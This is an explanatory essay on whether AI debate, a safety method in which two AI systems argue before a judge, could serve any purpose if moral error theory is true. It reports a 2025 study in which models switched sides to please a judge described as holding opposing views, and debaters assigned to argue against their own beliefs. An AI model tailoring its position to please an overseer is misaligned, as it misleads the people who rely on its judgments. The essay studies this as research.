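# What AI Debate on Ethics Could Achieve If No Moral Claim Is True

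## What do error theory, fictionalism and AI debate claim?

Moral error theory is the view that moral claims aim to state facts but that none succeeds, because nothing is right or wrong. The philosopher John Mackie gave the theory its name in 1977. Some philosophers who accept it recommend revolutionary fictionalism, or fictionalism for short, the view that people should stop believing moral claims but keep thinking and talking in moral terms as a useful pretence. In AI debate, a procedure from AI safety research, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human or AI judge picks the winner. The researchers who proposed it in 2018 hoped that the true answer would be easier to defend.

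AI debate is meant to find true answers, so it seems unable to do this for moral questions if no moral answer is true. People might still want such debates for other purposes, such as settling the facts behind a moral dispute or reaching an agreement they can live with. Philosophers and AI researchers have written very little about what AI debate could do if no moral answer is true, so most claims about it are inferences from two separate literatures.

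Suppose a doctor's patient carries a gene variant that causes a preventable cancer. The patient's sister has a 50% chance of carrying it too, and could take steps to prevent the cancer if she knew. The patient forbids the doctor to tell her. Two AI systems debate whether it would be wrong for the doctor to tell her anyway. The system arguing that it would be wrong will presumably talk about confidentiality and the patient's refusal, and the other will talk about the cancer.

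### Moral error theory

The usual argument for error theory has a conceptual step, about what moral claims commit people to, and an ontological step, about whether any such thing exists. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce (2001) illustrates these steps with phlogiston, the substance that chemists before Lavoisier thought burning bodies gave off. Those chemists agreed on when to use the word and could point to a flame as an example. They also believed that phlogiston is stored in bodies and escapes when they burn. Joyce treats this belief as non-negotiable, meaning that if speakers of another language denied it of their "schmogiston", we would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston". Nothing fits the description, so there is no phlogiston, and the chemist Georg Stahl could not have saved his theory by saying he had meant oxygen all along. Joyce argues that the same kind of error affects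 the Polynesian concept *tapu*, a kind of pollution that spreads by contact and can be washed away, and our own moral concepts.

Most error theorists think the non-negotiable part of morality is categorical reasons, which apply to people regardless of what they want. A hypothetical, or prudential, reason is one that a person has because an act would serve his or her aims. Suppose the doctor would lose his licence by telling the sister. If he wants to keep it, he has a hypothetical reason to keep quiet, but that reason goes away if he stops caring about the licence. Someone who calls it *wrong* to tell her seems to mean that the doctor has a reason to keep quiet even if he doesn't care about his licence or confidentiality.

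Mackie thought that ordinary moral words carry this claim to authority in their meaning. Lecture notes from Harvard (2018) describe his idea as "to-be-doneness", which an objectively prescriptive act would have built in. He gave two arguments that nothing has this property. The first starts from the fact that moral views vary a great deal between societies and moral disputes are unusually hard to end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* summarizes him, the best explanation is that moral judgments reflect the ways of life people take part in. If two cultures differ over monogamy, this is more plausible than that one of them perceives the moral facts less well. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) adds that cultures all over the world agree on physics and mathematics, and this contrast gives the argument its force. The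 argument isn't decisive, because people also keep disagreeing about historical questions that plainly have answers.

Mackie's second argument is from queerness, in the old sense of oddness. Its metaphysical half is that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe. Its epistemological half is that we would need a special faculty, unlike our ordinary ways of knowing, to detect them. Berker argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie was no kind of moral nihilist, but the arguments don't depend on what Mackie himself believed.

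Joyce's version puts less weight on strangeness and more on reasons. In outline:

1. If a person morally ought to do something, then he or she ought to do it whatever he or she wants.
2. If a person morally ought to do something, then he or she has a reason to do it.
3. So moral obligations require reasons that do not depend on what the person wants, that is, categorical reasons.
4. But all reasons for action depend in the end on the person's aims.
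5. So nobody is ever under a moral obligation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, an entry by Joyce, defends the second premise on the grounds that without it, a person could grant that an act is wrong, add that he has no reason to avoid wrongness, and have made no mistake. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, a theory of reasons that goes back to David Hume.

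Opponents can attack either step. Some deny that morality needs categorical reasons. For them, "wrong" might pick out, say, whatever makes people's lives go worse, and such things certainly exist. Others accept the conceptual step but see nothing odd in categorical reasons. They can point out that a person seems to have reason to believe what the evidence supports whether or not he wants to. Joyce replies in his entry that a theory on which reasons for *action* depend on aims does not obviously extend to reasons for belief. An error theorist who hopes to learn anything from a debate needs this reply to work, because a debate consists of reasons for belief. The philosopher David Lewis suspected that the conceptual dispute has no answer. He thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, that loosely speaking the word "value" might apply to something that fits it imperfectly, and that the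 choice between these ways of speaking is mostly a matter of temperament.

Joyce prefers to call moral claims "untrue" rather than "false". On some theories of language, a sentence about a thing that doesn't exist, such as the present king of France, is neither true nor false, and he wants error theory to allow for that. In the gene case, an error theorist can accept the sentence "telling the sister is not wrong", because on this view acts have no moral status. In ordinary talk the sentence would suggest that the doctor may tell her, but the error theorist doesn't mean that, because permissibility is a moral status too.

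Error theory is easy to confuse with three other views. Noncognitivists think that moral sentences aren't meant to state truths. A. J. Ayer took "stealing is wrong" to express a feeling about stealing, so on his view someone who says it isn't making an error. Relativists think that moral claims can be true relative to a person or group, so "telling is wrong" might be true in one society and false in another. Error theorists think it is true in neither. A skeptic about moral knowledge may think that moral truths exist but that nobody is ever justified in believing one. Error theorists also deny that there is moral knowledge, but because they think there are no moral truths to know.

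Few philosophers accept error theory. Of the 1,785 English-speaking philosophers who took Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, 1,024 answered a question about the nature of morality. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 5.27% of them (about 54 people) accepted or leaned toward error theory, including 3.91% who chose no other answer. The two realist answers were the most popular. Naturalist realism, on which moral facts are part of the natural world, got 31.64%, and non-naturalism got 26.56%. Constructivism, roughly the view that people's attitudes or agreements make moral claims true, got 20.80%, and expressivism, a modern form of noncognitivism, got 10.64%. So anyone who designs AI debates with error theory in mind is preparing for the possibility that a minority view is right.

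### The now-what question and make-belief

A person who accepts error theory still has to decide what to do with moral thought and talk. This is called the now-what question. Lutz's *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory* opens with Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending the theory. His friend Rachel, watching a news report about a serial killer, asks if he agrees that it's awful. Lutz takes the question of how Errol should answer to be about hypothetical reasons, because the "should" can't be a moral one. The question is then which policy would best serve goals that nearly everyone has, such as holding true beliefs and getting along with friends.

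Abolitionists argue that people should give up moral thought and talk, as chemists gave up phlogiston. Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner have defended this, partly because they think morality does harm. An abolitionist Errol might avoid answering yes to Rachel's question by telling her that he hates serial killers, and hope she doesn't notice the difference.

Conservationists answer that people should keep their moral beliefs in daily life and reject them in philosophical reflection. Jonas Olson, who defends this position, thinks Errol should believe that the killings are wrong when he talks to Rachel, but attend to error theory when he is in the seminar room. Lutz objects that Errol would then believe and disbelieve the same thing, and that labeling this "compartmentalization" does not solve the problem.

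Lutz's own proposal, substitutionism, is to replace each moral belief with an attitude that error theory does not undermine. The replacement can be a belief about a natural fact. For example, Errol gives up the belief that murder is wrong and instead believes that he disapproves of murder, or that his society's norms forbid it. The replacement can also be an attitude other than belief, such as a plan never to kill and to condemn those who do. Errol still says "murder is wrong", but he now uses the words to report his disapproval. Rachel will misunderstand him a little, which Lutz admits is a drawback.

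Joyce defends fictionalism. Fictionalists agree with abolitionists that people should drop moral belief, and with conservationists that moral thinking is worth keeping. Joyce recommends replacing moral belief with make-belief, the attitude people take to "Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street" when they are caught up in the stories. They think the thought and it moves them, but they would deny it if someone asked in earnest. The moral fiction is the set of moral claims that fictionalists agree to treat as true in daily life.

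Make-belief differs from belief in how the person would answer in a critical context, a setting such as a philosophy seminar where people question assumptions they make elsewhere. Suppose the doctor is a fictionalist. On the ward he thinks that it would be wrong to break the patient's confidence, feels the pull of the thought, and says so to colleagues without irony. In the seminar he says that nothing is wrong, including breaking the patient's confidence. Morris (2025), in a review of Joyce's *Morality*, reports that Joyce now calls the attitude "nondoxastic acceptance", meaning acceptance without belief, and compares it to being absorbed in a film. For most of the day the fictionalist's belief in error theory stays in the background, like a filmgoer's knowledge that the actors are only acting.

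A conservationist doctor would behave the same way in both places. The two positions differ only over whether the attitude on the ward is a belief, and Lutz suspects that the fictionalist can't deny that it is a belief and still expect it to guide action as a belief would. A devoted Holmes fan may tour London looking for the scenes of the stories, but she doesn't run to Baker Street to warn Holmes about Moriarty. Lutz argues that if make-belief stops someone from stealing, that person is acting on a claim he does not believe, which looks like what a fan would be doing if she did run to warn Holmes. Joyce's case for the pretence depends on its influencing action in this way, above all by counteracting weakness of will. Lutz allows that some self-deception might be worthwhile.

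### AI debate

The 2018 proposal came out of a practical difficulty. Developers can train an AI system by having people judge its answers, but the method fails when an answer looks good and has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training a second system to point the flaw out. Their game runs as follows:

1. Both systems see a question.
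2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one system's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, and the paper's example is to choose the system that said the most useful true thing. In the original design, the two systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one system to be honest and the other to lie. The gene case is similar in that the systems start from opposite answers. Debates are mainly for training, and once the systems have learned to debate, a user can ask for just the opening answer.

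Debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's example is a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska, the other proposes Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement raises something the judge had not thought of. The exchange ends when neither system expects to change the judge's mind again, even though they haven't discussed beaches or the price of flights. If both systems are strong, each will have picked the line of argument most likely to win, so one path through the tree of possible arguments is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score.

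Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take. They replace the human judge with *H*, a program that runs quickly (in polynomial time) and outputs true or false. By itself, *H* can answer only easy questions. If one system may offer a statement *x* for *H* to check, the answer to a question *q* is yes when *H* accepts some *x*, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). If an opponent may then reply with *y*, the answer is yes when there is some *x* that *H* accepts whatever the reply, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes a very long time. In theory, a weak judge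 can therefore supervise much stronger players.

Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since people are not programs and no real system plays perfectly. The proof also doesn't specify what *H* is for. Perfect play leads to whatever answer the judge's rule determines, and a different rule would lead to a different kind of answer. This may be the most useful feature of the result for someone who doubts that there are moral truths, though Irving and colleagues don't propose this use.

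"AI Safety via Debate" reports a first experiment in which debate helped a weak image classifier recognize handwritten digits. The paper acknowledges that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. It also raises the question of whether arguments would move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". An error theorist would ask what "wrong" means in that phrase, since error theory holds that no moral claim is true.

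Irving and Askell (2019) gave a partial answer a year later in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They separate actions that people consider good from actions that are good "in some objective and universal sense". They note that the existence of the second kind is controversial, and that nobody can yet train an AI system to aim at it anyway. Their target is human values, which they define roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, suitably corrected by reflection and with allowance for differences between groups. They take the right answer to be the one a person would give after having their biases pointed out, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. No one can run this experiment, so debate has to approximate it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*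 (2019), Irving describes the aim as compressing a very long stretch of human thought into a workable algorithm.

An error theorist could accept most of this. What a person would choose after long reflection is a question of psychology, and it may have a true answer even if no act is right or wrong. But Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, and they expect individuals and cultures to disagree even after reaching it. In such cases, they want an AI system to pick an action that is reasonable on either view or hand the question back to people. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. In the gene case, doing nothing means the doctor keeps quiet, which is what one of the two systems argued for.

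## Why could debate not find moral truth?

### One answer for every case

Suppose that error theory is true and that the judge in the gene case cares only about accuracy. One system argues that it would be wrong for the doctor to tell the sister. The judge should reject that claim because it is false, and should reject the claim that it would be wrong to keep quiet for the same reason. A judge can correctly answer every question of the form "Would it be wrong to do this?" by saying no, without hearing either system's arguments, so the debate cannot make the judge's answers more accurate.

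In the complexity analogy behind AI debate, extra rounds help only when the verdict of *H*, the program that stands in for the judge, depends on what the players say. If no moral claim is true, an *H* that has to be accurate about wrongness outputs false whatever the players say, so extra rounds wouldn't help.

Designers could instead have one system argue that telling would be wrong and the other that keeping quiet would be wrong. Both claims are false, so a judge who has to pick a winner endorses a falsehood either way.

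In the yes-or-no version, the system that says telling isn't wrong has the true answer, but its usual arguments, about the cancer and the sister's risk, don't explain why it is true. The answer would be true even if the sister had no chance of carrying the variant. A debate might still establish facts like the size of her risk, but whether telling is wrong doesn't depend on them.

A debater that wants the judge to accept the true answer for a good reason should therefore ignore the cancer and attack morality itself, perhaps with Joyce's argument against categorical reasons. The other system would then have to defend such reasons, and neither would discuss the patient or her sister any further. If both systems played perfectly and the judge rewarded accuracy, every debate about whether an act is wrong would become the same debate about whether anything is wrong.

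Real judges probably wouldn't reward a system for denying that any act is wrong. A judge who is sure that some acts are wrong may think the system is dodging the question, so a system trained to win before such judges would learn to talk about cancer instead. This is a problem for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If error theory is true, "telling is wrong" can be refuted in a few sentences, but the judge won't accept the refutation.

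Designers could forbid the move by ruling that neither system may question whether anything is wrong. Courts have a similar restriction, since a defense lawyer can argue that her client didn't break the law but can't expect to win by arguing that there is no such thing as law. The rule would keep the debate on the doctor's problem, but the judge would no longer be finding out whether telling is wrong. The verdict would mean that one side had the better case on the assumption that some acts are wrong. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, accepts that assumption and loses little. An error theorist thinks the assumption is false and would see the verdict as more like a claim about what is true in a story.

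The rule also undermines the judge's trust in the debate. Debate relies on one line of argument to represent the whole tree of possible arguments, and a judge who knows that the rules have cut off one side's best line can't trust the remaining line to represent the tree.

### The negation problem

An accurate judge answers no when asked if telling is wrong. Some philosophers object that even this answer commits the error theorist to a moral claim. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong is one of several who have raised the difficulty. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, derive it from two assumptions of standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The law of excluded middle holds that for every claim, either it or its negation is the case. Duality holds that every act is either permissible or impermissible. For the doctor, the derivation goes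 like this:

1. According to error theory, "telling is impermissible" is false.
2. By excluded middle, telling is not impermissible.
3. By duality, telling is permissible.
4. But "telling is permissible" is a moral claim too, so according to error theory it is false.

Error theory now makes the same claim both true and false. The third step matters to the doctor in practice because it sounds like permission to break a confidence.

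Pigden's *Nihilism, Nietzsche and the Doppelganger Problem* (2007) responds to a version of the objection that doesn't mention permission. As Atheist Ethicist's *The Absence of Moral Properties* (2016) summarizes it, the negation of a moral claim is itself a moral claim. If "telling is wrong" is false, then "it is not the case that telling is wrong" is true, so at least one moral claim is true. An error theorist can answer by limiting the theory to claims that give an act some moral status. Denying that telling is wrong doesn't give it a moral status, just as denying that a house is haunted doesn't describe a ghost.

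The version with permission needs a different answer. Pigden and Jonas Olson deny that the third step follows from the second. Olson says it seems to follow because of conversational implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. Someone who says "I've read some of your thesis" suggests that she hasn't read all of it, but she can add "in fact, all of it" without contradicting herself. Similarly, "Telling isn't wrong" suggests that telling is permissible, because people normally assume that an act must be either wrong or permissible. The error theorist can cancel that suggestion by adding that telling isn't permissible either.

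If Olson is right, neither answer to "Is telling wrong or permissible?" would be true. Designers should instead ask separately whether telling is wrong and whether it is permissible, and let the judge answer no to both. Anyone who reports the first answer to a doctor should also report the second, because a doctor who hears only that telling isn't wrong will probably conclude that it is permissible.

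Streumer and Wodak think we can give up duality because it isn't a rule of logic. Imagine a community whose members believe that every house is either spiritually pure or spiritually impure. An outsider who thinks spiritual purity doesn't exist says that "this house is impure" is false. By the steps above, the house is not impure, so it is pure, and the outsider has contradicted himself. Nobody outside the community would take this as proof that houses have spiritual properties. Streumer and Wodak conclude that the community's assumption was a substantive claim about houses, and that duality is likewise a substantive claim about acts. They add that "immortal" can't just mean "not mortal", or every inanimate thing would be immortal.

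Tiefensee and Wheeler, in *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, answer that the problem with duality results from a more basic one. A theory of meaning usually distinguishes two words by specifying when a claim using one is true and a claim using the other is false. Error theorists can't do this for "obligatory" and "permissible", because they think claims of both kinds are always false. Replacing duality with another account doesn't necessarily help. On one account that Tiefensee and Wheeler consider, an act is obligatory if it takes place in every morally good state of affairs. For "telling is obligatory" to be false, there must be a morally good state of affairs in which the doctor keeps quiet. Error theorists think there are no morally good states of affairs, so on this account they can't say the claim is false.

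Tiefensee and Wheeler also point out that because error theorists take moral claims to be false in all circumstances, they need a way to distinguish the meanings of those claims. Some theories identify a sentence's meaning with the set of possible situations in which it is true. On these theories, "telling is wrong" and "keeping quiet is wrong" would both have the empty set as their meaning, so the two systems that argued for them would be defending the same claim.

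The purity analogy still seems to deserve some weight, because it is hard to believe that logic could refute someone who denies that houses are spiritually pure. Tiefensee and Wheeler compare this reply to Gottlob Frege's confidence in a principle about sets that seemed consistent to him until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. Streumer and Wodak's *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?* (2023) defends the original position, arguing that duality is much more contentious than philosophers often assume. But an analogy can show at most that some theory of meaning must work for error theorists, who would still like to know what that theory is. Behrens's *A semantics for moral error theory* (2024) proposes one based on truthmakers and falsemakers, the things that would make a sentence true or false. It argues that a claim which only moral facts could make true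 must have at least one non-moral falsemaker, and that error theory is then compatible with classical logic.

If Tiefensee and Wheeler are right and no such theory succeeds, designers can't fix the problem by rewording the answers, because error theorists haven't explained what a question about wrongness means. That failure would also seriously weaken error theory, and with it any argument from error theory that debate can't find moral truth. Designers who don't want to wait for this to be settled can leave out moral words and ask, for example, whether telling the sister would break the hospital's rules.

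Another group of error theorists stops the derivation at the second step. They hold that "telling is wrong" and "telling is not wrong" both presuppose something false and so have no truth value, like claims about the present king of France. *Defending the Kratzerian presuppositional error theory* (Salinger 2021) fits this view into the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory, in which words like "ought" and "may" rely on a standard for ranking possibilities. Salinger treats that standard as undefined in ordinary moral talk. On this view, the judge's "no" is no better than "yes", and the judge needs a third option, such as "the question rests on a false assumption". Streumer and Wodak doubt the comparison with the king of France. "Barack Obama has supernatural powers" attributes a nonexistent property to a real person, and it seems plainly false, while its denial seems plainly true. If moral claims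 are like that, "no" is the right answer.

Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, keeps duality and separates two senses of "permissible". An act is strongly permissible if something justifies it when it would otherwise be wrong, which is what people usually mean when they say it is permissible to kill in self-defense. An act is weakly permissible if there is no reason against it, as when people say it is permissible to pour some coffee. Any act that isn't wrong is weakly permissible. An error theorist can accept that telling the sister is weakly permissible, because this means only that there is no moral reason against it, much as calling the universe godless doesn't give it a supernatural property.

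Hamer's distinction suggests that the clearest questions for debates are "Is there any moral reason against telling her?" and "Is there any moral reason that justifies telling her?" An error theorist can answer no to both without contradiction. No is also the accurate answer, for this act and every other, so better wording doesn't give the debaters any moral reasons to find.

### Agreement and benchmarks

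If ten people read a thermometer and all report 20 degrees, the temperature is probably about 20 degrees, because that would explain why they agree. Suppose ten judges watch the debate about the doctor and all conclude that telling is wrong. If no act is wrong, the wrongness of telling can't help explain their agreement, which must come from something else, such as a similar upbringing or the skill of one debater. Adding judges doesn't help. A majority vote can correct individual mistakes when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but here every judge who votes that telling is wrong is mistaken.

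People can also agree on a mistake about physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ball that shoots out of a curved tube. Many people expect it to keep curving, but it goes straight, as anyone can check by rolling a ball through a tube. There is no comparable test for whether an act is wrong, which is why error theorists care so much about where moral intuitions come from. If a process would have produced an intuition whether or not it was true, then the fact that many people share the intuition is no evidence that it is true.

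Agreement might still be some evidence against error theory for someone undecided about it. If judges from very different cultures watched debates and came to agree on ethics, Mackie's argument from disagreement would be somewhat weaker. Joyce's argument would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how much people disagree. Agreement among AI judges would be weaker evidence than agreement among people from different cultures, because developers train many AI systems on similar text.

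LaCroix and Luccioni raise a related problem for tests of AI systems in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), arguing that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a system is. A benchmark is a dataset with a metric for scoring a system's answers, and it needs a ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare them with. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A developer could score a car by how closely its choices match the average response. A high score would show that the car does what respondents say they want, but LaCroix and Luccioni object to treating it as a measure of whether the choices are right. They say that designers of moral benchmarks assume moral realism without argument, though they don't claim that it is false. They list error theory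 among the views on which the assumption fails.

LaCroix and Luccioni probably go too far in saying that benchmarking ethics would be impossible if realism were false. If people's agreements make moral claims true, as some constructivists think, a benchmark could measure how well a system tracks those agreements. Benchmarking would be impossible if error theory were true, because there would be no moral truths to serve as correct answers.

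They also consider an objection based on image classifiers, which can be right or wrong about which pictures show a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist. The objection is that a system could be right or wrong about ethics in the same way. They reply that the pictures exist, so the classifier has something real to match. A fictionalist could try to supply an equivalent by writing down what the moral fiction contains. A system could then be right about the fiction, but that would provide no knowledge of whether telling the sister is wrong.

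Unlike a benchmark, debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. But its inventors assumed that there was an answer for the systems to find. Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they already know, and count how often the judge answers correctly. They can't run that test on "Is telling wrong?" without first deciding which answer counts as correct.

People's expectations of a moral AI system should therefore depend on what they think morality is, as Frank and Klincewicz (2016) argued in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*. A realist can hope for a machine that detects moral properties people have missed, which they call a moral microscope. An antirealist, such as an error theorist, can expect a machine only to form moral judgments the way people do. Frank and Klincewicz compare this machine to a weather model, which predicts an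 outcome from a set of conditions. It could predict how people would judge the doctor without implying that their judgment was true.

They note that a realist would have trouble checking the microscope. If its output was that telling is wrong, people could compare that answer only with their other values, principles and judgments about cases. A machine that simulated human judgment might pass the same check. So realists who use debate to look for moral truth also face a serious difficulty, even though they believe there is a moral truth to find.

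### Belief as a substitute for truth

If moral questions have no true answers for a debater to defend, a researcher might instead call a debater honest when it argues for what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. To study debate on subjective questions, they measured the debaters' beliefs before any debate began, reasoning that a speaker lies only if it disbelieves what it says.

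The researchers started with 300 questions. Most were moral scenarios, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating, and 50 were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered each question five times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then rephrased the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all the debates.

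Before some debates, a model could choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's beliefs, all four models often switched to the side that judge would presumably favor. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. The models rarely switched without such a description. The real judge did not adopt the described personality and was instructed to be objective.

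Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Carro and colleagues rated the models with Elo scores, the chess rating system, and found that all four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. They take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But they also had GPT-5-chat separately compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and they also tended to cite more evidence. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

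When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six model pairings. Designers can partly fix this defect in the format by having both sides write at the same time.

The judge's own views may explain much of the finding about belief, which looks more promising because it suggests that judges can detect sincerity. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates, and 77.7% in consultancy, where one model argues and the judge asks it questions. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, though they did not measure those beliefs. The debaters seem to have had similar priorities. For instance, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. If the judge shared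 most of their views, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too, and may have won for that reason.

The researchers also concede that their measure of belief is fairly weak. A fictionalist would object more specifically that a model could have passed the consistency test while treating morality as a useful pretence. A person absorbed in the Holmes stories will say five times out of five that Holmes lives on Baker Street, however anyone phrases the question. Only a critical context would reveal that this is make-believe, and the researchers didn't ask the models whether anything is really right or wrong.

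A better measure of belief would still leave the main problem, which is that a sincere belief can be false. Carro and colleagues say that their design can't measure the judge's accuracy, because the questions have no agreed correct answers. If error theory is true, a system that sincerely believes telling is wrong is mistaken. A system that believes error theory can sincerely argue only that neither telling nor keeping quiet is wrong.

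One developer might train its debaters and judge to put a patient's confidentiality first, while another trains its own to put a relative's health first. If the sincere debater wins each developer's run of the gene debate, both winners are honest by this definition. But the first developer's judge would advise the doctor to keep quiet, and the second's would advise him to call the sister.

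## Is there still a reason to debate, and a better argument?

### What the participants want

If error theory is true, neither developer's judge gives the doctor morally right advice, and someone might ask what legitimate purpose the debate could have. Error theorists think nothing is morally acceptable, so they can't take "legitimate" to mean that. But they can still ask whether anyone has a hypothetical reason to hold the debate, that is, whether it would serve somebody's aims.

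The doctor may want to keep his licence and be able to explain himself to the hospital's board. A debate that found the relevant rule would help with both. The sister, if she knew the variant existed, would want to hear about her own risk, and even a brilliant argument for not telling her would be no use to her. The patient wants the matter closed and may have a reason to oppose the debate altogether. Designers who call a debate useful should therefore say whom it would help.

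This answer assumes that people can have hypothetical reasons and that one debater can have a better argument than another. Some critics of error theory think the theory rules out both.

### Reasons to believe

Error theorists reject moral reasons because they would be categorical. Their opponents reply that reasons for belief are categorical too, so anyone who gives up moral reasons must give up reasons for belief as well. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. Cosker-Rowland, in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, sets it out roughly as follows:

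1. According to moral error theory, there are no categorical reasons.
2. If there are no categorical reasons, there are no epistemic reasons, meaning reasons to believe something because the evidence supports it.
3. But there are epistemic reasons.
4. So there are categorical reasons.
5. So moral error theory is false.

The second step relies on examples such as dinosaur bones, which seem to give everyone a reason to believe that dinosaurs once lived, even people who would rather not believe it. An error theorist might claim that there can be reasons for belief even if there are no moral reasons, because moral reasons are reasons for action. Cosker-Rowland answers that error theorists accept that children drown and that people can save them, but doubt that the fact that a child is drowning could count in favor of saving the child regardless of what anyone wants. If no fact can count in favor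 of an act in this way, it is hard to see how one could count in favor of a belief.

Terence Cuneo gave the best-known version in 2007. According to Cowie's *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), Cuneo thought that denying epistemic reasons has three bad results. Nobody would have an epistemic reason to believe anything, including error theory. No belief would be justified or rational. And there would be no valid arguments for anything. The last result would make AI debate pointless, because a judge would have no grounds for preferring a debater who cited a study of ten thousand families to one who read out a horoscope.

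Jonas Olson and other error theorists reply that a theory can be true even if nobody has a categorical reason to believe it. Cowie explains that this reply needs evidential support to be different from a categorical reason. If a departure board lists a train at 8:25, the board makes it probable that the train leaves then, and an error theorist can accept this while denying that anyone has a categorical reason to believe it. Cuneo's result about arguments, by which he means arguments whose premises give evidence for their conclusions, follows only if evidential support is itself a categorical reason. Logicians usually call an argument valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true, and this definition doesn't involve reasons.

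Chris Heathwood, by contrast, thinks a reason to believe it rained is just a fact that makes rain more probable, such as the fact that the streets are wet. Facts about epistemic reasons would then be ordinary facts about probability, which error theorists can accept. Heathwood thinks moral reasons can't be reduced in this way. "This would cause pleasure, but there is no moral reason to do it" makes sense, while "this makes rain more probable, but it is no reason to believe that it rained" sounds incoherent to him.

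Cosker-Rowland gives counterexamples to Heathwood's account of what "reason" means. Being in the office today makes it more probable that a healthy person will die there today, but it hardly seems a reason to believe that they will. Requiring a high probability doesn't help. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills is almost certainly not pregnant, but the pills are no reason to believe that he isn't. These cases are less of a problem for a debate judge, who can ask how much a statement changes the probability of a claim without calling it a reason. The man would be just as unlikely to be pregnant without the pills, so they don't change the probability.

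Cowie combines the two replies into a dilemma. If epistemic reasons are something more than evidential support, an error theorist can deny that they exist and still accept that evidence supports beliefs. If they are only evidential support, they aren't mysterious, and the error theorist's objection to moral reasons doesn't apply to them. The companions-in-guilt argument fails in both cases.

To defend the third step, Cosker-Rowland argues that anyone who is thinking knows that there is thought. People who know something have some justification for believing it, and a justification is a reason, so there are epistemic reasons. Cowie answers that the justification could consist merely in having evidence. He admits that this may revise the ordinary idea of knowledge, but points out that error theorists have already accepted that torturing innocent people for fun isn't wrong. Cosker-Rowland finds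 this inconsistent, because error theorists won't allow the same kind of revision for moral concepts.

Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist*, makes a similar complaint about Olson, who by 2018 took epistemic claims to be about whether beliefs fulfil their function. Olson had argued that moral talk must be about categorical reasons because it is supposed to have authority even over people who don't care about morality. For example, a liar can't escape criticism by saying that he doesn't care. Murphy points out that a man who rejects evolution can't escape criticism by saying he doesn't care about evidence, either. This seems right, and it challenges error theorists who rely on Olson's argument. But Murphy's point concerns what people mean when they tell someone what he *should* believe, and a judge can find that a study makes a claim more probable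 without telling anyone what he should believe.

Cosker-Rowland's later paper, *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments* (2015), argues that moral and epistemic reasons are the same relation. One use of "is a reason" can cover both, as in "the child's drowning is a reason to believe she needs help and to help her." If the relation sometimes holds, its strangeness is no longer a good ground for denying that it holds elsewhere. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) gives a similar example. Alice denies that there are ghosts or ghouls because she thinks nothing spooky exists. If science then discovers ghosts, she needs a new reason to deny that there are ghouls.

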